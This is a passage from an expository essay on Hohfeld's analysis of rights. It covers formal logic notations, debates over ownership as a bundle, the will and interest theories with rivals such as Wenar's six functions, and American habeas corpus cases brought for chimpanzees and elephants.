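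The number of claims doesn't by itself distinguish ownership from a set of promises. If nobody owned the computer, but B, C, D and E had each promised A not to use it, A would again have four claims. If a sixth person, F, then joined them, F would have no duty to A, having promised nothing, whereas F would have a duty on arrival if A owned the computer. Sreenivasan uses this difference to define a right in rem as one where everyone, including any newcomer, has the duty at first, although the holder may later release some of them. Hohfeld had something like this in mind when he called the separate rights "actual and potential".

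### The same relations in symbols

Logicians have been writing Hohfeld's positions as formulas since at least the 1960s. A recent example is by Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026), in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, who want to define privacy precisely enough for an algorithm to detect when someone violates it. Their notation needs only a few symbols:

- O(B→A) means "B has a duty to A that …";
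- E(B) means "B sees to it that …";
- ◇ means "it is possible that …";
- ¬ means "it is not the case that …".

Let *u* stand for "the computer is in use". The main parts of A's ownership then look like this:

| Position | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A's claim against B | O(B→A) ¬E(B) *u* | B has a duty to A not to use the computer |
| A's liberty against B | ¬O(A→B) ¬E(A) *u* | A has no duty to B not to use it |
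| A's power to let B use it | ◇E(A) ¬O(B→A) ¬E(B) *u* | A can bring it about that B has no duty to A not to use it |
| A's immunity against C | ¬◇E(C) ¬O(B→A) ¬E(B) *u* | C cannot bring it about that B has no duty to A not to use it |

Markovich and colleagues write a right against the world by joining the formulas for each pair of people with "and". A's claims over the computer become four joined formulas, one each for B, C, D and E. Lending the computer to B deletes the formula for B. Selling it to him replaces all four with new formulas in which every duty is owed to B.

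Their own formulas are about private information. A person's privacy includes a liberty not to tell anyone a certain fact. They call this liberty on its own a weak permission, and protect it with an immunity, so that nobody else can give her a duty to reveal the fact. Sometimes another person can't avoid knowing the fact, such as a live-in helper for someone with a disability. Her privacy may then include a power to forbid the helper to pass it on.

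The same phrase can also need different formulas in different laws. Hungarian citizens have a right to know what assets their politicians have declared. Members of parliament must publish their declarations, so citizens have a claim against them, but local representatives must publish theirs only if a citizen asks, so citizens have a power against them.

The formulas do require some choices that prose can leave open. In this logic, B cannot owe A both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it, although B can owe one of these duties to A and the other to C. Real lawmakers don't always avoid such conflicts. Michael Green, in a review for the online law journal Jotwell, imagines a lawmaker who gives Joe a duty to Fred to wash Fred's car and also a duty to Fred not to wash it. Hohfeld's scheme, unlike this logic, allows Joe to have both duties.

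### Do we need all eight positions?

The symbol for duty is the only specifically legal one in the formulas. The others stand for acting, possibility and negation, which we need for talking about almost anything. This suggests that we need fewer than eight basic positions, and in 1985 the legal theorist Andrew Halpin argued that the eight reduce to two.

A liberty is the absence of a duty, and an immunity is the absence of someone else's power, so every term in Hohfeld's two tables can be defined using duty and power. If a power is just the ability to change duties, directly or through other powers, then duty is the only basic legal idea needed.

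The last step goes too far. Punching a stranger creates a duty to pay compensation, so it would count as exercising a power, a result Raz's account avoids. To exclude the punch, we need to add a condition about why the law attaches the duty to the act, which the symbol for possibility doesn't express.

Green questions the earlier step of treating a liberty as only the absence of a duty. He compares two women who have no legal duties to anyone. Jane has none because no lawmaker has authority over her. Martha has none because a lawmaker has given her permission to do whatever she likes. On Hohfeld's definition they have the same liberties, although the law has addressed only Martha. Green also asks what happens if a lawmaker gives Joe a duty to wash Fred's car and a liberty not to. Two duties can conflict, but this duty and this liberty can't, because having the liberty means not having the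 duty.

A defender of Hohfeld can reply that Joe's problem is a conflict between two rules, and that his position is whatever remains once a court has decided which rule prevails. Hohfeld argued similarly that when English common law conflicted with the separate rules of equity, only one of the two conflicting rules was genuine law. Martha may also differ from Jane partly in having an immunity. For example, if a national parliament gave Martha her permission, her town council may be unable to take it away. This isn't the whole difference, since parliament could have given her the permission without the immunity.

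Having fewer terms also makes some statements more awkward. Without the word "immunity", we would have to say that it is not possible for Congress to bring it about that a citizen has a duty to kneel. Wenar keeps the four positions that people call rights and omits the tables of correlatives and opposites, which seems a sensible compromise for most purposes. The other four terms are still useful for describing things from the other party's side.

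### Is ownership really one right?

When A sells her computer to B, C's duty to A ends and a new duty to B begins. C may never hear about the sale, and she leaves the computer alone both before and after it. Several property theorists take this to suggest that Hohfeld's way of counting duties misses something about how ownership works.

The legal philosopher James Penner has argued since the 1990s that ownership is a single right. Rostill (2024) sets out Penner's view in *The Pluralities of Property*. For land and goods, the right has three parts: a right to exclude others from the thing, a power to let them use it and a power to give it away. Penner says these parts form one right, not a small bundle, because our interest in deciding for ourselves how a thing is used justifies them together. An owner who could never let anyone in would be badly served, so the right to exclude is "like a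 gate, not a wall". Penner leaves out a power to sell because he thinks selling also requires a power to make bargains, which serves a different interest.

Penner also rejects Hohfeld's count of duties. In his view, C has one general duty not to interfere with other people's things, whoever they belong to. This view is appealing partly because Hohfeld's method produces so many duties. In a town of 10,000 people who each own a hundred things, it gives almost ten billion claims, and each resident owes about a million duties. Penner objected that people would have to know who owned each thing to comply, which he called "outlandishly epistemically onerous".

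Sreenivasan doubts that Hohfeld's account requires so much knowledge. He imagines a hiker who hears in the morning that a landowner is dying and that his daughter will inherit the estate. By evening the hiker can't tell which of them owns it, but he knows he has a duty to stay out. In another example, a man on a bridge is thinking of throwing an anvil over the side. He can see people below, and he doesn't need their names to know he has a duty to each of them not to throw it.

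Sreenivasan then grants Penner's objection for the sake of argument and adds to Hohfeld's account the rule that an owner who has a property claim against one person has a similar claim against any other person. C can now work out that she has a duty to the computer's owner, whoever that is. This answers the objection but also gives Penner part of what he wanted, since C now learns of her duty from a general rule about property.

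Henry Smith, an American property scholar, objects to the bundle picture for a different reason. Smith (2011), in *Property Is Not Just a Bundle of Rights*, argues that it leaves out structure. Diamond and graphite are both made of carbon atoms, and you can't tell them apart without knowing how the atoms are arranged. The law could in theory list every possible use of a piece of land and specify who may do what to whom, but this would take far too much work. Instead, it draws a boundary and requires everyone but the owner to keep out. The owner can then grow crops, build a house or sit in the garden, and the law doesn't need to mention any of these uses.

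Smith adds that the parts of ownership affect one another, unlike sticks in a bundle. If the public gains a right to walk across your land, you can no longer turn walkers away, and it also becomes harder to grow plants there or eat dinner in peace.

Smith and Thomas Merrill put the right to exclude at the centre of a textbook for law students. Munzer (2011), in *A Bundle Theorist Holds On to His Collection of Sticks*, replies that this makes property look simpler than it is. Over the years, his own students had argued that the right to use or the power to transfer was central, and he thought their arguments had some merit. He also notes that state law might treat a right to use a public park as property, even though the person who has it can't keep anyone else out.

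Debts cause a similar problem. A creditor can sell a debt, but it is hard to see how a stranger could trespass on one. Rostill reports that Penner once tried to explain how a duty of non-interference protects debts but has since given up. Penner now says the owner of a debt has powers to deal with it but no right to exclude others. If so, exclusion can't be what all property has in common, though it may still be central to owning a house or a computer.

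The parts of ownership may still belong together for a reason. A mechanic can list the parts of a bicycle without denying that bicycles are for riding. Newman (2017), in *Hohfeld and the Theory of in Rem Rights*, tries to reconcile Hohfeld with his critics along these lines. As Green explains the argument, Hohfeld broke property into parts without explaining why they belong together, which left room for an explanation. Newman argues that we need some rules that people can follow just by looking at things, without first asking what their relationship to the owner is. Hohfeld could accept this and still say that the resulting duties hold between people.

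Hohfeld knew that his scheme needed a theory of how positions combine, but he died before writing one. Balganesh and colleagues point out that we can't know whether he would have treated a bundle as the sum of its parts. Some of his successors have tried to supply such a theory. Anna di Robilant and Talha Syed, for example, build property around four positions: a liberty to use, a claim to exclude, a power to transfer and an immunity from expropriation. Apart from the immunity, which protects against the state, these positions are close to those in the computer example.

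Penner needs more than a common purpose, because he says that ownership is one right instead of a bundle. In his early work, he argued that it is one right because a single interest justifies all three parts. Rostill argues that Penner's 2020 book gives up the single interest but keeps the single right, which leaves it unclear what unites the parts. Several interests could still justify the parts as a package, so the theory may survive the change. But most bundle theorists could also accept a package with several justifications.

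The remaining disagreement is mainly about what happens when lawmakers change one part. Suppose a new law lets anyone use an idle computer between midnight and six. Hohfeld's list makes the change easy to state. Each of A's four claims gets narrower, and she can still use, lend and sell the computer. Smith would add that she has lost more than six hours of a machine she wasn't using, because she can no longer keep private letters on it.

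## An infant, a judge and a pension: is there one concept behind all rights?

A computer's owner benefits from her immunity, but not every immunity benefits the person who has it. Your city council probably has no power to award you a pension, so by Hohfeld's definition you have an immunity against its awarding you one. H. L. A. Hart, who came up with this example, thought it odd to call this immunity a right.

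The other positions have similar cases. You have no duty to assault people in the street, so you have a liberty not to assault them, but nobody would list this among your legal rights. Herstein mentions an immunity from inheriting property because of one's gender, which few women would want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares rights to engagement rings, which are rings with a certain function. If rights work in the same way, we need to know their function as well as their form.

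Philosophers have debated for centuries between two answers to what all rights have in common. Will theorists, such as Kant and Hart, argue that a right gives its holder control over another person's duty. Interest theorists, such as Bentham and Joseph Raz, argue that a right serves or protects its holder's interests.

### Control or benefit

In *Legal Rights and Moral Rights* (2025), Kramer imagines a country where John has two duties. He must pay each of his parents at least $5,000 a year, and he must report them to a surveillance agency if they grumble about the government. Both duties concern his parents, but he owes them only the money, and they have no claim that he inform on them. A theory of rights should explain this difference.

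As Kramer states the will theory, X has the claim that goes with a duty if and only if X is "competent and authorized" to control the duty's existence and enforcement. X is competent if X has the mental and physical abilities to make the choices involved, and authorized if X has the necessary powers. Suppose that Ben owes Ana £100. Hart described three stages at which someone like Ana has control:

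| Stage | Ana can hold Ben to the debt | Ana can let him off |
|---|---|---|
| Before any breach | by keeping the debt in force | by cancelling it |
| After Ben fails to pay | by suing him | by not suing |
| After a court rules for Ana | by insisting on the remedy | by waiving it |

Hart called the right-holder a "small scale sovereign" over the other person's duty. The theory works well for a computer's owner, who has a right because she can decide who may use the machine. It also explains John's case, if his parents can release him from paying them but only the agency can excuse him from informing.

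Interest theorists think the owner has a right because owning things is good for her, and that her control matters only so far as it is part of that good. In Raz's version, the best known, X has a right if X can have rights and, other things being equal, some aspect of X's well-being is reason enough to hold someone else to a duty.

Kramer, himself an interest theorist, has a different formula. X has a claim if and only if X is the kind of being that can hold claims and the matching duty "inherently" protects some aspect of X's situation that is, on balance, typically beneficial for a being like X. The protection is inherent if nobody can fulfil the duty without protecting that aspect. "Typically" allows for exceptions, such as an inheritance that brings more trouble than it is worth. Getting $5,000 a year is typically good for a parent, but being reported to the authorities by one's son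 is not.

Raz asks what justifies the duty, while Kramer asks what the duty does. Suppose the government made John support his parents only to save money on state pensions. Their right would be somewhat doubtful on Raz's formula, because their well-being would not be the government's reason for imposing the duty. On Kramer's formula they would have a claim, because the duty would still protect them.

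### The infant

An infant can't waive a duty, sue anyone or decide whether to accept a settlement, so according to the will theory, an infant has no right against torture. Neither do comatose adults, people with severe dementia or animals.

Will theorists can say that everyone has a strict duty not to torture an infant, even though the infant isn't a right-holder. Nigel Simmonds, for example, thinks our moral concern for very small children is for their welfare, whatever they choose. As they grow up, some of our duties come to depend on what they want, and he thinks the will theory captures this change.

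Hart was less comfortable with the result, and allowed in a footnote that parents or other representatives could exercise a child's rights. But then the parents have the control, so by the theory's own test the right should be theirs. We could say that the right is still the child's because the parents must use their control for the child's sake, but this moves toward the interest theory, as Valentini (2023) points out in *Rethinking moral claim rights*.

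The will theory also has trouble with competent adults, because nobody can waive certain claims. You can't permit someone to enslave you or torture you to death, so on the will theory you have no right against either. Yet the theory does give you a right against someone touching your left foot with a feather, because you can permit that. Wenar calls this a peculiarity of the theory, but it seems to be a more serious problem than that.

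Kramer adds some everyday examples. A worker usually can't agree to work for less than the minimum wage, because if some workers could, others would come under pressure to do the same. Under the will theory, she therefore has no claim to the minimum wage. The theory has the same problem with criminal law, since in most countries prosecutors, not victims, decide whether to bring a case.

Hillel Steiner, another will theorist, answers that *someone*, such as the prosecutor, usually has the relevant control. Wenar replies that your right against torture would then belong to the district attorney. Hart made a larger concession, accepting that the will theory was satisfactory only for a lawyer dealing with "ordinary" law, and not for individual rights under a constitution.

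Kramer admits that all these objections beg the question, because a will theorist who denies that infants have rights won't be persuaded by being told that they do. The objections still have some force if the will theory is meant to describe what people ordinarily mean by "right", since most people would sooner give up the theory than deny that infants have rights.

Kramer also has an argument that doesn't rely on such examples. Hart's account gives the right-holder a power to keep a duty in force as well as a power to end it. But there must be a default when nobody uses either power, and a duty such as the duty not to trespass normally continues. It continues while the landowner sleeps, without her doing anything, so it is hard to see what her power to keep it in force would be. If a right requires both powers, there are very few rights even in property and contract law, where the will theory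 usually does best.

A will theorist could reply by requiring only that the right-holder have the power to end the duty. Kramer thinks the more modest versions of the will theory have turned into the interest theory, but this version need not, because being able to release someone from a duty is a form of control whether or not it benefits the holder.

### The judge and the winning ticket

A judge has a right to send a convicted criminal to prison, but the law doesn't give her this power for her own benefit. A traffic warden's right to issue parking tickets likewise exists for the sake of motorists. These rights are hard for an interest theorist to explain, because any benefit a judge gets from sentencing people can't be enough to justify putting them in prison.

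Raz faced this problem with a journalist's right to protect his sources. He accepted that the journalist's own interest is too weak to justify the right, so he also appealed to the public's interest in an independent press. Raz's formula requires the right-holder's interest to be sufficient to justify the right, and the philosopher Frances Kamm objected that the journalist's interest is not sufficient if the justification depends on other people's interests. The same problem arises when the state pays child benefit to parents, who have a right to the money because of their children's needs.

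Wenar argues that the interest theory needs its reference to the *holder's* interests. If a position counted as a right whenever it served anyone's interests, the theory would cover the judge, but it would probably also cover your immunity against a pension, which presumably serves local taxpayers.

Kramer answers that the judge's power is not, strictly speaking, a right. His theory is about who holds claims, and the power to sentence isn't a claim. The judge is therefore not a counterexample, but the theory no longer explains what all rights have in common.

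The interest theory can also imply rights where there seem to be none. If your husband buys a winning lottery ticket, you may have a strong interest in the lottery paying him, but you have no right that it do so. Raz's formula doesn't clearly explain why your interest fails to count. Kramer's word "inherently" helps, because nothing in the content of the lottery's duty guarantees you any benefit. The lottery can fulfil that duty by paying your husband, who may then lose all the money at a casino.

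Valentini describes two other cases. In the first, an elderly woman is struggling to cross the street, and you are the only person who can easily help. You ought to help because of her interests, but Valentini thinks most people would deny that the woman has a claim to your help the way a baker has a claim to payment for his bread. People may disagree about this case. In the second, Valentini's cousin has given her a cheap and ugly ornament, which she put at the bottom of a closet and forgot. Valentini has a right that nobody steal it, though she has almost no interest in having it.

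Raz would say that everyone has an interest in a working system of property. Valentini replies that this makes the owner's interest no more important than anyone else's, so it can't explain why the right belongs to the owner. Kramer can answer more simply that it is typically good for people if others leave their belongings alone, even when a particular belonging is ugly.

### Mixing the theories and replacing them

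Sreenivasan has tried to combine control and interests. On his hybrid theory, Y has a claim that X do something if and only if Y's control over X's duty matches, by design, the amount of control that is best for Y. The computer's owner should have a lot of control, and has it. You are better off being unable to waive the duty not to enslave you, so you can lack that power and still have a right. The infant has no control and would gain nothing from having any, so it can have a claim too.

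The theory also gives a good answer about the lottery. You have no control over its duty to pay your husband, but some control would be very useful to you, so the two don't match and you have no right. Now suppose you have a baby, who would also benefit from the money. The baby has no control over the payout and couldn't use any, so the two match, which by itself would give the baby a right to the winnings. Sreenivasan avoids this result by requiring the match to be "by design", since nobody withheld control from the baby for the baby's own good. This seems to work, though it makes the answer depend on what the rules are for, which can be hard to establish.

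Demand theorists emphasise what a right-holder is in a position to demand. Joel Feinberg imagined a legal system with just and reasonable duties to look after people, but in which nobody owed these duties to the people they benefited. Everyone might be treated well, but no one could claim good treatment as their due. Feinberg thought people in this system would lack something that matters for their dignity. Gilbert (2025), in *Rights and Demands*, draws a stricter connection, on which my duty to you is equivalent to your standing to demand that I do what the duty requires.

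This helps with rights that can't be waived. A prisoner can demand that her torturer stop, even if she could never have given him permission to start. But an infant can't demand anything, and a judge who passes sentence isn't demanding something that the criminal owes her. Gilbert avoids part of the difficulty by limiting her theory to what she calls "demand-rights", without claiming that all rights are demand-rights.

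More recently, Setiya (2025), in *What is a Right?*, proposed explaining natural rights in terms of consent. If you are holding an umbrella and don't consent to my taking it out of your hand, I normally have a reason not to take it. But if the umbrella is mine and you have a duty to return it to me, your lack of consent no longer gives me that reason. On this account, when B has a claim that A do something, A's lack of consent gives B no reason not to make A do it.

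Setiya argues that the will, interest and demand theories can't explain why someone who owes you an action has no claim against your making them perform it. The test gives a sensible result for the lottery, since the lottery's refusal would still be a reason for you not to help yourself to your husband's winnings. Promises are harder, because if you promise to come to my party and then change your mind, your refusal still looks like a reason for me not to drag you there. Setiya's principle holds only "other things being equal", and this qualification may have to cover a lot of cases. The principle is also only about claims, so it leaves out the judge's power.

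### Six functions instead of one

Wenar drops the assumption that rights have a single function. He begins with the view that any position, or any combination of positions, is a right. This lets in the infant's claim and the judge's power, but also your immunity against a pension. To exclude the immunity, he adds that a position is a right only if it does at least one of six things:

- exempts its holder from a general duty, as a sheriff's right to break down a suspect's door does;
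- gives its holder discretion, as a chess player may take a pawn or leave it;
- authorises its holder to change people's positions, as a judge's right to sentence does;
- protects its holder from harm or paternalism, as the infant's right does;
- provides for its holder in need;
- entitles its holder to some specific performance, such as the payment of wages.

The immunity against being given a pension does none of these, because a pension wouldn't normally harm you. Your liberty not to assault strangers isn't an exemption either, since there is no general duty to assault them. Simmonds imagined a man whose devil-may-care reputation would suffer if he received a pension. It sounds more natural to say that he has a right not to be given one, and Wenar takes this as support for his theory.

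The theory also covers rights that both older theories miss. You may restrain someone who is attacking a stranger, although this liberty doesn't give you control over another person's duty and doesn't exist for your benefit. A judge who has to impose a fixed sentence has a right to impose it, although she has no choice and gains nothing from it.

Wenar chose the six functions by looking at examples of rights, so it isn't surprising that they fit. He doesn't think there is a deeper reason why there are exactly these six, and says we would have to look to history for an explanation. He also assumes we know who holds which claim, and deliberately sets aside what makes a duty *owed to* one person and not another, which the lottery example raises. In 2013 he proposed an answer based on what people want in their roles, for example as parents or journalists. Valentini objects that belonging to a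 class of beings who want a duty fulfilled doesn't give anyone a distinctive moral position toward that duty.

### Doubts about the whole debate

Other writers have concluded that the will theory and the interest theory aren't really rivals, because they describe different things. In Valentini's summary, Siegfried Van Duffel argues that there are two kinds of right, one consisting in a sovereign's control and the other in the protection that a sovereign gives to someone's interest. In his view, the will theory describes the first kind and the interest theory the second.

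Tim Hayward doubts that any account of what it is to owe a duty to someone is satisfactory. He traces the disagreement to the Kantian and Humean traditions, and is sceptical that anyone can reconcile them. Wenar similarly says that the dispute became a proxy for one between Kantians, who want rights to secure equal freedom, and welfarists, who want them to make people's lives go better. A reader who accepts that, by definition, children can't have rights won't object to a moral theory that gives them none.

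Valentini's argument is about claims, which most philosophers regard as the clearest of the four positions. She thinks a good definition should pick out one distinctive moral position and fit the main things people say about claims, but she argues that no definition can do both. When we say that children have a claim to education, we mean that their interests justify giving someone, in this case adults, power over other people's duties. When Valentini says that she has a claim to her ornament, she means that she herself has the power, though society's interests justify it. So the person said to have a claim is sometimes the one whose interests justify the power and sometimes the one who holds it.

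Valentini compares the word "claim" to "spife", an invented word for anything that is either a spoon or a knife. If you ask for a spife to eat your soup with, you may get a knife. One solution is to stop talking about claims in moral philosophy and say directly who can waive or enforce a duty and whose interests justify this. She doesn't object to activists using the word, because campaigners often want to leave the details open.

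Da Silva's *In Defense of Claim Rights* (2024) replies that claims do mark a single position, that of the person a breach would wrong. If an education authority could have provided a school place but didn't, it wrongs the child who goes without, and may owe her an explanation or compensation. Why she has this standing is a separate question. In Da Silva's view, Valentini confuses classifying rights with justifying them.

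This seems right but incomplete. We can often agree that an act wronged someone without agreeing about why. But will and interest theorists disagree about what makes someone the wronged party, and Da Silva's definition doesn't settle that. Being wronged may also be too broad a test for having a right. Nicolas Cornell describes a person who overhears a lie told to someone else, acts on it and comes to harm. Cornell thinks the liar wronged the eavesdropper, even though the liar didn't owe the eavesdropper a duty to be honest.

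In *The Architecture of Rights*, Frydrych (2015) suggests that we can do without the debate. He separates models of rights, which list the basic kinds, from theories, which assign all rights an ultimate purpose. He thinks the will and interest theories are flawed beyond repair and unnecessary. A court can work out whether Leathem had a claim or only a liberty without deciding whether rights are ultimately about choice or welfare. But it needs a theory more when the law imposes a duty without saying to whom it is owed.

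### Three ways for rights to be a family

If no single concept covers all rights, we might call rights a family. This could mean that the word "right" has several meanings, as "bank" can mean a financial business or the side of a river. It could mean that a right has several parts, as a coat has sleeves and buttons. Or it could mean that the word's uses are related by overlapping similarities but have no feature common to them all, which the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called "family resemblance".

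Hohfeld thought that "right" had several meanings. The best evidence for this is that an argument like Lord Lindley's fails when the meaning changes partway through.

Hohfeld also held that "in the strictest sense" all rights are claims. The legal scholar Glanville Williams said that no one ever has a right to *do* something, only a right that someone else do something or refrain. This usage would have prevented Lindley's mistake, but it doesn't match ordinary English. The American Constitution gives Congress the sole right to declare war, which is a power. Thomas Hobbes wrote of a state of nature in which everyone has a right of self-defence and nobody has a duty not to attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore treats "all rights are claims" as a proposal about how to use the word. Anyone may adopt the proposal, but it doesn't show that it is a mistake to speak of a judge's right to sentence.

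The meanings of "right" are also more closely connected than those of "bank". "He robbed one bank and fished from the other" is a pun, but "The infant has a right not to be tortured, and the judge has a right to sentence whoever tortures her" is not, even though the infant's right is a claim and the judge's is a power. Wenar calls "right" *systematically* ambiguous, like "free", and thinks ordinary speech about rights can be perfectly rigorous if speakers know which positions they mean.

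The comparison with a coat works for particular rights, such as ownership, which has several parts. Wenar compares most rights to molecules built from four kinds of atom. But the infant's claim and the judge's power aren't parts of a single right. Some rights, such as the liberty that comes with a driving licence, have only one part.

The remaining possibility is that rights share only a family resemblance. Wenar says that no single function belongs to all rights, just as none belongs to all furniture. History gives this some support, because the word spread from case to case and need not have kept a feature common to all its uses. The earliest medieval debates in recognisably modern terms were about active rights, such as whether the pope had a right to rule an earthly empire and whether the poor had a right to take what they needed from the surplus of the rich. Words for passive rights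 seem to have come later. Governments then used rights to define the duties of officials, and popular movements used them to demand protection for people who had been excluded.

Wenar's theory is stricter than this comparison suggests. He states exactly when a position is a right, which Wittgenstein thought we couldn't do for a word like "game". Valentini considers family resemblance as a way to keep the word "claim", with a person's right to bodily integrity near the centre of the family and children's rights further out. Yet she says every member has some connection with power over other people's duties, which is at least a thin common element. Van Duffel thinks one word covers two different things, so he fits better with Hohfeld. Hayward is harder to place, since he doubts we can settle what a claim is without first choosing a moral tradition.

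Family resemblance probably best describes how people came to use the word "right" so widely, but it is little help to someone who has to respond to a right and needs to know whether it involves a claim, a liberty, a power or an immunity.

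## Chimpanzees and an elephant in court: must a right-holder have duties?

Most people think an infant has claims even though it has no duties. Since 2013, American judges have had to decide whether the same could be true of a chimpanzee or an elephant. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has asked them to treat some animals as legal persons, meaning beings that can hold legal positions in their own name. The group relies on habeas corpus, a procedure in which a judge orders whoever is holding a prisoner to justify the detention or end it.

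### Tommy, Hercules, Leo and Happy

Tommy was a chimpanzee whom Patrick Lavery kept in a shed on a trailer sales lot in Gloversville, New York. The Nonhuman Rights Project argued that chimpanzees are self-aware and make their own choices, and it asked judges to extend the meaning of "person" to them under the common law, which judges develop case by case. It didn't ask for better living conditions or accuse Lavery of breaking any law on keeping wild animals. A trial judge refused the request, and the New York Appellate Division upheld the refusal 5–0 in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* (2014). Justice Peters wrote that chimpanzees can't bear legal duties or answer for their actions, and that this made it inappropriate to give them rights such as the right to liberty.

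Hercules and Leo were young chimpanzees at Stony Brook University, where researchers used them to study how primates move. The group wanted them sent to a sanctuary in Florida. Earlier judges had heard only the group's side, but in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Stanley* (2015), Justice Barbara Jaffe had the university argue its case too. She sat in the New York County Supreme Court, which is a trial court, and dismissed the petition because the ruling on Tommy bound her. She added that efforts to extend rights to chimpanzees might succeed some day.

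Happy, an Asian elephant, had lived at the Bronx Zoo for some 45 years when her case reached the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. Two companions had died, and the zoo kept her apart from its only other elephant because they didn't get on. The Nonhuman Rights Project petitioned in 2018 to have her moved to a sanctuary, and the zoo's chief veterinarian answered that the move would endanger her health. The trial judge was "extremely sympathetic to Happy's plight" but felt bound by the earlier cases. In June 2022 the Court of Appeals ruled against the group by five votes to two in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny*.

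Chief Judge DiFiore wrote for the majority that habeas corpus protects humans "because they are humans". She thought extending it to an elephant would destabilise society, and mentioned farming, medical research and pet ownership. She repeated Peters's point about duties more cautiously, saying that legal personhood is "often connected" with the capacity to take them on. Two judges dissented. Judge Wilson would have sent the case back for a hearing on whether Happy's confinement was unjust, and Judge Rivera would have ordered the elephant's transfer.

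### From Colorado to Hawaii

In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court ruled 6–0 against five elderly African elephants, with one justice not taking part. It relied mainly on the wording of a Colorado statute that allows "any person" to use habeas corpus. The court concluded from a general statutory definition and two dictionaries that "person" meant a human being. The statutory definition fits that conclusion awkwardly, because it includes corporations. The court argued more convincingly that legislators who wanted to let animals sue would have said so plainly. It added that the ruling did not reflect its regard for "these majestic animals", as Merrill reported in *Elephants denied 'personhood' must sue to leave Colorado zoo*.

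The group has kept losing since then, though not every decision has been unanimous. In 2025 it filed a petition for Billy and Tina, two elephants the Los Angeles Zoo was about to send to Tulsa. They were there by the next morning, and the court said that only humans could use the procedure in California. A former justice of Pakistan's Supreme Court and a Harvard law professor criticise that answer in the Los Angeles Times' *Why captive elephants deserve their day in court* (2026). In July 2026 Michigan's highest court declined to hear a case about chimpanzees at a zoo. Justice Welch dissented, and according to WEMU's *Michigan Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in U.P. zoo* (2026), she thought the lower court had misapplied social contract theory.

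Two cases have gone further. WPXI's *Court orders advance animal rights group's lawsuit against Pittsburgh Zoo* reports that a Pennsylvania judge issued a habeas order for five elephants. The order opened the way to a hearing at which the zoo would have to justify keeping them, unless it first got the case dismissed, but it didn't free them. The case was still pending in July 2026. Hawaii's Supreme Court heard arguments on 9 November 2026 about Mari and Vaigai, two elephants who share an exhibit of about 1.5 acres at the Honolulu Zoo. Two lower courts had ruled against them, the second in January, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*.

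In 2016, an Argentine judge granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee called Cecilia and ordered her transfer from a zoo to a sanctuary in Brazil.

### What the group wanted for Happy

The group said that Happy had a "right to bodily liberty". If an elephant can have legal positions at all, but can't have duties, then Happy has no duty to stay in the zoo and has always been at liberty to leave. This liberty doesn't help her, because the zoo can shut the gate. Wilson pointed out that New York judges had spoken of the "natural liberty" of wild animals in *Pierson v Post* (1805), a dispute between two men over a fox. But nobody in that case had a duty to leave the fox alone.

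Happy therefore needed a claim that the zoo not confine her. In the case of Hercules and Leo, the group had described bodily liberty as an "immunity-right" and complained that Peters had confused it with a "claim-right". An immunity could be useful to an animal, for example by preventing anyone from becoming its owner. But an immunity against ownership would not have been enough for Happy, because a kidnapper can lock up a victim he doesn't own. The group preferred immunities because it thought a holder didn't need to be able to bear duties, but it could have said the same about claims.

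There was also a power to start the proceeding, which New York gives to the detained person or someone acting on that person's behalf. If the petition is valid, the judge has a duty to issue the writ, and a judge who refuses must pay the detainee $1,000. Happy couldn't use this power herself, so the group used it for her. Jaffe accepted that the group could act for the chimpanzees, since the statute didn't limit who might act for a detainee. The trial judge in Colorado disagreed, because the group hadn't shown that it was better placed than the zoo to speak for the elephants. That worry is reasonable when the group and the zoo disagree about what would be good for the animals.

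The remedy was also a problem, because Happy would have remained in captivity at the 2,300-acre California sanctuary that had offered to take her. DiFiore took this as an admission that Happy had no right to liberty, and another New York court had dismissed a chimpanzee's case in 2015 simply because the group wanted a transfer. But Happy might have a narrower claim not to live alone on about an acre, without having a claim to be free from all confinement.

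Wilson cited cases in which English judges had used habeas corpus to move children from one guardian to another. In 1724 they gave a ten-year-old, Frances Howland, to her uncle, although she was "very unwilling" to leave the woman she lived with. The case supports Wilson's view that habeas corpus can be used to transfer custody, but it is weaker evidence that the one being moved has a right to be moved. The uncle said that her father's will had made him her guardian, so the judges may have been enforcing his right rather than hers.

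The group also accepted that the zoo complied with every regulation on keeping elephants. That didn't rule out a claim, since a landlord can meet all the fire regulations and still owe a tenant other duties. But the zoo's duty then had to come from the common law, and DiFiore complained that the dissenters had found no source for it there. Wilson answered that judges had used the writ to free enslaved people and battered wives when the law gave their captors general authority over them. He proposed weighing the value of Happy's liberty against the zoo's "right" to confine her. If her right is a claim and the zoo's is a liberty, the two can't both exist, as with the shipping firms in *Mogul*. A judge could instead weigh the two sides' interests before deciding which of them has the right.

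### Two ways for rights and duties to go together

Peters wrote that courts had always recognised "the correlative rights and duties that attach to legal personhood". Hohfeld used "correlative" too, but he meant something else. We can separate two theses:

- **Correlativity:** if A has a claim against B, then B has a duty to A.
- **Reciprocity:** if A has claims, then A must have duties too, or at least be able to have them.

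Correlativity is true by definition. If Tommy has a claim that Lavery not confine him, then *Lavery* has a duty to Tommy. Nothing follows about what Tommy owes to Lavery or anyone else. Wilson saw this, quoted Hohfeld's example of the landowner, and concluded that "the holder of a right need not have a duty at all".

Correlativity doesn't imply reciprocity. Suppose an adult and a baby are alone on an island. The adult has a duty not to hurt the baby, so the baby has a claim against the adult, even though the baby owes the adult nothing.

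We can get from the correlativity of claims and duties to the conclusion that a right-holder must have duties by adding a premise, such as that nobody may have a claim against others unless they have the same claim in return. Suppose A has a claim that B not attack him. The premise then gives B a claim that A not attack B, and because claims correlate with duties, A has a duty to B not to attack him. The argument is valid, but the premise is about fairness and needs a separate defence that can't come from Hohfeld's tables.

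Peters also cited a law dictionary that quoted Salmond's definition of a person as any being that the law regards as "capable of rights and duties". On this definition Tommy isn't a person. But it doesn't follow that only persons in this sense can have claims, or that habeas corpus is only for them.

### The social contract and the infant

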